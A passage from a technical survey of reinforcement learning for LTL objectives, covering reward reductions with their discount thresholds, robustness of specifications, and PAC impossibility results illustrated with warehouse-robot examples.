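The difficulty is the choice of $\zeta$. Suppose the robot must inspect a room infinitely often and can choose between two rooms. The first has the faulty door from the earlier example, which lets the robot in only half the time. The second is always open, but its floor gives way with probability $c$ at every step. The first room is the better choice, because the floor of the second is certain to give way eventually. In the new environment the first room is still worth 1/2. In the second room, the robot reaches the sink before the floor gives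 way with probability

$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+\zeta c}.$$

With $\zeta = 0.99$ and $c = 0.001$, this is about 0.91, so the learner chooses the room where it is certain to fail. It chooses correctly only if $\zeta > 1/(1+c)$, the same threshold as for the discount factor at the gate.

Hahn and colleagues prove that a sufficient value of $\zeta$ always exists. For a positional policy, let $v$ be the true probability of satisfying the formula and $m$ the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the part of the product where it will stay. The probability of reaching the sink lies between $v$ and $v + (1-\zeta)m$. There are finitely many deterministic positional policies, so the best value of $v$ exceeds the next best by some gap $\delta$. If $(1-\zeta)m < \delta$ for all of these policies, any that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises $v$.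 In the example, $m$ is $1/c = 1000$ and $\delta$ is 1/2, so any $\zeta$ above 0.9995 is safe. But both $m$ and $\delta$ depend on $P$.

Theorem 5 of Alur and colleagues restates this result. For every environment and LTL formula, the reduction preserves optimal policies beyond some threshold. That threshold can depend on the environment, whereas Definition 5 requires a single reduction that works for every $P$.

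The threshold disappears if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. For any value of $\zeta$, such a policy reaches the sink with probability 1, and any policy that can fail reaches it with lower probability. Such a policy existed in 19 of the 21 models on which Hahn and colleagues tested their method, so good results there are only weak evidence that a default value of $\zeta$ is safe for harder tasks.

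Even in these easy cases, a low $\zeta$ can lead to a poor policy. In one model, route *a* has accepting transitions all along the way but none after it ends, while route *b* has none until its end, where they recur forever. With $\zeta = 0.5$, a run with 20 accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 0.999999, which is hardly distinguishable from 1 during learning. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. For low $\zeta$, the estimated values of the two routes were equal, and the resulting policy mixed them and satisfied the formula half the time. The estimate for route *a* fell to the correct value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

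### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, stay with discounted sums but use two factors, $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < 1$. In accepting states the reward is $1-\gamma_1$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_1$. Elsewhere the reward is 0 and the factor is $\gamma_2$. A robot that stays in accepting states forever earns exactly 1. A robot that starts in an accepting state and returns every $n$ steps earns

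$$\frac{1-\gamma_1}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2^{\,n-1}},$$

which is close to 1 if $\gamma_2$ is much closer to 1 than $\gamma_1$ is.

With $\gamma_1 = 0.99$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.9999$, a patrol that inspects a room every 100 steps is worth about 0.51, just more than the faulty door. One that inspects it every 200 steps is worth only 0.34, so the learner prefers the door. Raising $\gamma_2$ to 0.99999 increases the slower patrol's value to 0.84. A designer who knows the number of states could set $\gamma_2$ high enough for the longest fixed route. But if the robot must wait for a door that opens with a small unknown probability, no value of $\gamma_2$ chosen in advance is always high enough.

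Using Theorem 4 to merge the two factors into one gives Theorem 6. With the factors above, the robot leaves an accepting state for the sink with probability $1 - 0.99/0.9999$, or about 0.01. The new environment is therefore very similar to that of Hahn and colleagues with $\zeta = 0.99$, except that the robot receives the reward at the accepting state instead of in the sink. Like Theorem 5, Theorem 6 guarantees optimality only beyond a threshold that depends on $P$. It doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the designer must still know something about the probabilities to choose the factors.

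In practice, users pick a large default value and hope that it is above the threshold. The drawback is that with $\zeta = 0.9999$ the robot makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink once. A large default also guarantees nothing about the original task. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues has a PAC guarantee when treated as a goal in itself. A learner can therefore reliably find a near-optimal policy for the chosen discount factors, but how well that policy satisfies the formula still depends on which factors were chosen.

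### Does eventual discounting remove the threshold?

Voloshin and colleagues set the second factor to exactly 1. Their method, eventual discounting, gives a reward of 1 at each accepting state and applies the discount factor $\gamma$ only there, so the time between visits doesn't reduce the return. Hahn and colleagues had already used a similar pair of factors in 2020. In the example with actions A and B, A is now worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and B only $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the learner correctly chooses A for every $\gamma$.

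The 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues describes the method as a framework that "preserves optimal behaviors". But *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* groups it with the methods that preserve optimality only for a suitable discount factor, and choosing that factor requires knowing the transition probabilities.

The second assessment is right. Under eventual discounting, a run with $k$ accepting visits earns $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, this is the probability of reaching the sink in the method of Hahn and colleagues with $\zeta = \gamma$. The two methods therefore rank policies identically when they count the same visits, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ eventual discounting also sends the robot into the room with the weak floor.

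The theorem that Voloshin and colleagues prove is consistent with this. It bounds the loss in satisfaction probability by

$$2\log\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) \sup_\pi O_\pi,$$

where $O_\pi$ is the expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail. As long as the supremum is finite, the loss vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the weak floor, however, $O_\pi$ is 1000, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is at least 20, which is useless for a probability. Getting the bound down to 0.1 would take a $\gamma$ of at least 0.99995, and a designer would need to know $c$ to work that out.

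### A reduction without a parameter

Open Problem 2 of Alur and colleagues asks whether any step-wise reduction from LTL to rewards, either discounted sums or limit averages, preserves optimality without depending on $P$ at all. For limit averages the answer appears to be yes. It follows from two results above, although Le and colleagues claim to have solved only Open Problems 1 and 4:

1. The reward machine of Le and colleagues, which stores the transitions that the robot has seen, preserves optimality for every $P$. The program can build it from the states, actions, labels and formula alone.
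2. The product construction moves the machine's memory into the environment and leaves a plain reward function. Every policy keeps its value, so a policy with the best limit average in the product yields one with the best limit average under the machine.
3. By the first step, that policy also has the best chance of satisfying the formula.

The machine of Le and colleagues updates its memory from the whole transition, including the action, while the machines of Alur and colleagues use only the next state. This difference does not affect the reduction, because $q_2$ may depend on the old state, the action and the next state, and can therefore carry out either kind of update. The combined reduction has $q_1 = 0$ and uses no random exits, so there is no exit probability to choose. If a reward machine already counts as a reward-based specification, the first step is enough, because a translation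 is a reduction that leaves the environment unchanged.

The later paper *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), which Bansal co-wrote, describes the method of Le and colleagues as limit-average optimization on product MDPs. This is the same combination, but the paper does not connect it with Open Problem 2.

For the four-state warehouse and its three-state automaton, the reduction without a parameter can need up to $24 \times 2^{96}$ states, or about $2 \times 10^{30}$, while the method of Hahn and colleagues needs 13, including the sink. Users of existing tools therefore still have good reason to prefer a small environment with a guessed parameter. For discounted sums, whether a reduction can do without the parameter depends on how small errors in the transition probabilities affect the two kinds of objective.

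## Robustness, and what can be learned from samples

A learner never knows the transition probabilities exactly, because it can only estimate them from samples. A policy that is best for the estimate is useful only if it is also good in the true environment. Alur and colleagues call two environments δ-close if they have the same states, actions, initial state and labels, and no transition probability differs by more than δ. Under their Definition 6, a specification $\varphi$ is robust if, for every environment $\mathcal M$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that every δ-close environment $\mathcal M'$ satisfies

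$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal M', \varphi) \subseteq \Pi^{\varepsilon}_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal M, \varphi),$$

where $\Pi^{\varepsilon}_{\text{opt}}$ is the set of ε-optimal policies.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's simulation lemma shows that discounted sums are robust. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing each transition probability by at most δ changes the value of any policy by at most $|S|\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With four states and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of one in a million in each probability changes a policy's value by at most 0.04, where values can range from 0 to 100.

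### A small error that ruins the best policy

Michael Littman and colleagues showed in 2017 that safety specifications are not robust, and Alur and colleagues give a slightly modified example (Theorem 7). It resembles the earlier choice between parking in an aisle and dashing for a protected bay. Suppose that in the true environment no forklift ever enters the aisle and the bay is locked. Then parking satisfies "never collide" with probability 1, and dashing always ends in a crash.

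Now suppose the learner's estimate is off by δ in two places: a forklift hits the parked robot with probability δ at each step, and the dash succeeds with probability δ. In this estimate, a parked robot is certain to be hit eventually, so the best policy is to dash at once and succeed with probability δ. In the true environment, that policy has value 0. This happens for every positive δ, so making the estimate more accurate doesn't solve the problem unless the error is removed entirely.

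A discounted reward of 1 per safe step avoids the mistake. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, parking has a value of about 99 in the estimate and dashing about 1, so the robot parks. Discounted sums are robust because they give little weight to distant collisions, but for the same reason the robot also parks when the forklift is real.

Limit averages are not robust either, since they can express safety exactly. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that reachability is not robust with an example that amounts to two gates, one jammed and the other opening with a tiny probability $x$ at each step. Changing the probabilities by $x$ can switch which gate is jammed, so a robot that waits at the gate that used to open will wait forever.

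### Robust reductions

Robustness also matters for reductions, because a PAC-MDP learner finds near-optimal policies and may never find an optimal one. Optimality preservation alone guarantees nothing about a policy that is only near-optimal for the new task. Under Definition 7, a reduction is robust if for every task and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $\varepsilon' > 0$ such that

$$f\big(\Pi^{\varepsilon'}_{\text{opt}}(\bar{\mathcal M}, \varphi')\big) \subseteq \Pi^{\varepsilon}_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal M, \varphi).$$

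Every robust reduction also preserves optimality. An optimal policy for the new task is ε′-optimal for every ε′, so it yields a policy for the original task that is ε-optimal for every ε.

By Theorem 8, no robust step-wise reduction leads from safety to a robust specification that always has an optimal policy. This rules out reductions to discounted sums. The proof uses the aisle and the bay. Let $\mathcal M$ be the environment without a forklift and $\mathcal M_\delta$ the one with the two small changes.

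1. The program never sees the probabilities, so it produces the same output for both environments. Only the new transition probabilities differ. Each of them is a weighted sum of old ones with weights that add up to at most 1, so $\bar{\mathcal M}$ and $\bar{\mathcal M}_\delta$ are also δ-close.
2. Fix some $\varepsilon < 1$. Robustness of the reduction provides an $\varepsilon'$ for $\mathcal M$, and robustness of $\varphi'$ then provides a δ for $\bar{\mathcal M}$ and this $\varepsilon'$.
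3. Take an optimal policy $\bar\pi$ for $\bar{\mathcal M}_\delta$. It is ε′-optimal in $\bar{\mathcal M}$, so $f(\bar\pi)$ is ε-optimal in $\mathcal M$.
4. The reduction preserves optimality, so $f(\bar\pi)$ is also optimal in $\mathcal M_\delta$. There the robot must dash, and dashing has value 0 in $\mathcal M$. This is a contradiction.

The first step needs a limit on how many real steps one new step can take. Alur and colleagues note that the result extends to any fixed limit. In Open Problem 3, they ask whether a robust reduction from LTL to discounted sums exists if one new step can take unboundedly many real steps.

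Such a step could be "stay parked until something happens". If a forklift comes with any positive probability, this step ends in a collision with probability 1. If the probability is zero, the step never ends. The new environment can therefore change abruptly when the old one changes only slightly, and the proof no longer applies. With such steps, the simulator might also run for an unlimited time before it returns a state, which Alur and colleagues expect to make simulation computationally hard. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answers two of their four open problems, but not this one.

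### Discounted sums without the robustness requirement

Theorem 8 leaves open whether a step-wise reduction to discounted sums could preserve optimal policies without being robust, which is the discounted half of Open Problem 2. The answer appears to be no. The argument below is inferred from material in the paper but does not appear there.

1. Suppose such a reduction exists for safety. The new environment is finite, and if the new objective is a reward machine, its finite memory can become part of the states. For discounted rewards, some deterministic positional policy is then always optimal, and there are only finitely many of these policies.
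2. Let δ shrink through 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Some policy $\bar\pi$ must be optimal in $\bar{\mathcal M}_\delta$ for infinitely many of these values.
3. Discounted values vary continuously with the transition probabilities. Since $\bar\pi$ is at least as good as every other policy for arbitrarily small δ, it is also at least as good at $\delta = 0$, and so it is optimal in $\bar{\mathcal M}$.
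4. The policy $f(\bar\pi)$ would then have to be optimal both with the forklift, where the robot must dash, and without it, where the robot must park. No policy is both.

Any step-wise reduction from safety to discounted sums must therefore depend on the probabilities in some way, as the thresholds for $\zeta$ and γ do.

For limit averages the third step fails, because the value of parking is 0 for every positive δ but 1 at $\delta = 0$. Theorem 8 covers only robust targets, so it does not rule out a robust reduction to limit averages. The reduction of Le and colleagues is robust, with $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon$. The difficulty now lies in learning a good policy for limit averages.

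### No bound on the number of mistakes

By Theorem 9, no algorithm is PAC-MDP for safety specifications. The failure of reductions does not prove this on its own, because a learner need not use rewards.

The proof uses two versions of an environment with two aisles, A and B. The robot starts in A and at each step can stay there or move to B for good. In the first version, A is safe and a forklift hits the robot in B with probability δ at each step. In the second, the forklift is in A and B is safe. The best policy in each version stays safe with probability 1.

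No policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in both versions when $\varepsilon < 1/2$. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the first version must keep the robot in A forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because a robot that moves to B is eventually hit. In the second version, a robot following the same policy is hit in A with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Suppose that, with probability at least 0.9, a PAC-MDP learner outputs at most $N = 1000$ policies that are not near-optimal. Consider its first 2001 rounds and let $\delta = 0.00005$.

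- In either version, the learner sees no collision in these rounds with probability at least $(1-0.00005)^{2001}$, which is about 0.905.
- In either version, the promise holds with probability at least 0.9. At least 1001 of the 2001 policies are then near-optimal.
- Both happen together with probability at least 0.8.

Without a collision, the data are exactly what the learner would see in a third environment with no forklift. If the learner runs there, then with probability at least 0.8 a majority of its 2001 policies must be near-optimal for the first version, and the same holds for the second version. Two majorities of the same 2001 policies would share at least one policy, but no policy is near-optimal in both versions. The two events therefore cannot both happen, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1, which contradicts the total of at least 1.6.

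A larger $N$ does not help, because we can always choose a smaller δ in the proof. Alur and colleagues add that the result extends to reachability and limit averages.

Theorem 8 does not follow from Theorem 9. In a robust reduction, the required accuracy $\varepsilon'$ may depend on the transition probabilities, but the bound $h$ cannot. A robust reduction to discounted sums, followed by a PAC-MDP learner for them, could therefore need a number of samples that depends on the probabilities, and Theorem 9 does not rule this out. Theorem 9 does not follow from Theorem 8 either, because Theorem 8 does not cover learners that work without a reduction.

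### Which formulas can have a bound

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) independently proved that a PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed $H$ the first $H$ steps of a run always decide whether it holds. Alur and colleagues restate this result as Theorem 10. Their Theorem 9 gives one safety formula that no PAC algorithm can learn, while the result of Yang and colleagues rules out every formula that is not finitary.

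They start with "eventually h" in an environment where the robot begins in a state g. One action leads from g to h with probability $c$, the other leads with probability $c$ to a dead end q, and otherwise the robot stays in g. A second environment swaps the two actions. Any policy's probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so a learner that has never seen the robot leave g can do no better than guess. After $N$ samples, the chance that it has seen no exit is at least $(1-c)^N$. To keep the failure probability below $p$, it needs

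$$N \ge \frac{\log(2p)}{\log(1-c)}$$

samples. For $p = 0.1$ this is about 1,600 samples if $c = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million if $c$ is one in a million. The bound applies even to learners that can sample any state and action directly, without first having to get there.

To extend the argument to other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has what they call an uncommittable word, a sequence of labels that satisfies the formula but, after any number of repetitions, can still be continued in a way that violates it, or the reverse. For □◇b, one such word has b holding at every step, because b could stop holding for good at any time. If g and h have the label {b} and q has none, a run that leaves g satisfies □◇b exactly when it goes to h, so the lower bound carries over.

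For finitary formulas, the learner can work in the product with an automaton and use a known algorithm for rewards over $H$ steps. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most

$$\left(\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon}\right)\log\frac{1}{p},$$

where $|S|$ counts the states of the product. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, so a guarantee may exist and still be of little practical use.

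Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that an objective has a PAC guarantee if, for every ε, there is a horizon such that any two runs that agree up to it differ in value by at most ε. Discounted rewards meet this condition, so the negative result does not apply to them. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after step 688 add up to less than 0.1. "Eventually h" does not meet the condition, because two runs can agree for any finite number of steps and still have values 0 and 1.

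Yang and colleagues also tested existing methods in their 2021 paper. They built 15 learners by combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards, including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, with three standard learning algorithms. One test used the environment with g, h and q, with five values of $c$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. The other used a grid in which the robot sometimes fails to move and some cells trap it forever. For each learner and test, they estimated 105 success rates, where success meant learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum.

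In every case the success rate rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of $c$ required more samples. Yang and colleagues describe this increase in the number of samples required as exponential. They lowered $c$ by a constant factor of about 3.2 from one setting to the next, so even the theoretical lower bound grows by roughly that factor each time. Experiments like these cannot prove an impossibility, but they do show that the problem already affects standard methods in an environment with three states, and that a user who does not know $c$ cannot tell which curve applies.

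### What the learner would need to know

Guarantees are possible again if the learner knows something about the environment in advance. The simplest assumption is a lower bound on all positive transition probabilities, which some statistical model checking methods use. If the learner knows that no positive probability is below 0.001, 4,603 steps in an aisle without a collision show with 99% confidence that there is no forklift. Without such a bound, no number of collision-free steps is enough to show this.

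In 2014 Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu gave a PAC algorithm for LTL. According to Alur and colleagues, it assumes a known transition structure, meaning the learner knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Yang and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose the robot leaves g with probability $c$ whichever action it takes, but one action then leads to the target 90% of the time and the other only 10%. Swapping the actions leaves the set of possible transitions unchanged, so the learner can't identify the better action from that set. It still has to wait about $1/c$ steps to leave g and observe where an action leads.

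Two papers from 2024 use other time scales. Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi assume the recurrence time is known. Jothimurugan and colleagues group this under mixing time, which is roughly how long a run takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. For reachability, Bansal, Jakub Svoboda and Krishnendu Chatterjee base a PAC guarantee on the "expected conditional distance", which the 2025 tutorial describes as a stochastic bound on the length of runs.

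Another option is to weaken the guarantee. An algorithm by Pranav Ashok and colleagues runs for a time budget set by the user, then returns a policy and the smallest ε it can certify for that policy. That ε can be 1, in which case any policy would meet the guarantee.

### Learning without a deadline

Open Problem 4 asks whether any algorithm learns all LTL specifications in the limit. Le and colleagues prove that one does. After reducing the formula to limit averages, they solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ a PAC algorithm for discounted sums runs with

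$$\gamma_k = 1 - \tfrac{1}{k}, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \tfrac{1}{k}, \qquad p_k = \tfrac{1}{k^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the allowed failure probability. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

The remaining rounds eventually produce policies optimal for the limit average. As γ approaches 1, $1-\gamma$ times the discounted sum approaches the limit average. A policy whose limit average is $g$ below the optimum therefore has a discounted sum roughly $gk$ below the optimum in round $k$, which exceeds the tolerance $1/k$ for large $k$. Because there are finitely many deterministic positional policies, every such policy within the tolerance is optimal for the limit average after some round $k_0$.

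This argument requires deterministic policies. A policy that left a safe aisle with a tiny probability at each step could lose almost no discounted reward and still eventually fail with certainty.

According to Le and colleagues, this is the first convergence proof for limit averages that makes no assumption about how the environment behaves under a policy. Earlier proofs typically assumed that the robot could always return to where it had been.

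The algorithm has no stopping rule, because $k_0$ depends on the unknown probabilities. Suppose the forklift hits a parked robot with probability 0.00005 at each step and a dash for the bay succeeds one time in ten. With a reward of 1 per safe step, parking has the higher discounted value until roughly round 180,000, although dashing is the better policy. The output does not show when the policies become correct, and by Theorem 9 no other algorithm could have a bound that holds in every environment.

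Alur and colleagues note that existing learners for LTL work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states. They take this as a sign that the theory needs better measures of difficulty, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. Their impossibility proofs rely on events that decide whether the task succeeds but are too rare to appear in the samples. The proofs do not apply if a designer can rule out such events or put a lower limit on their probability.
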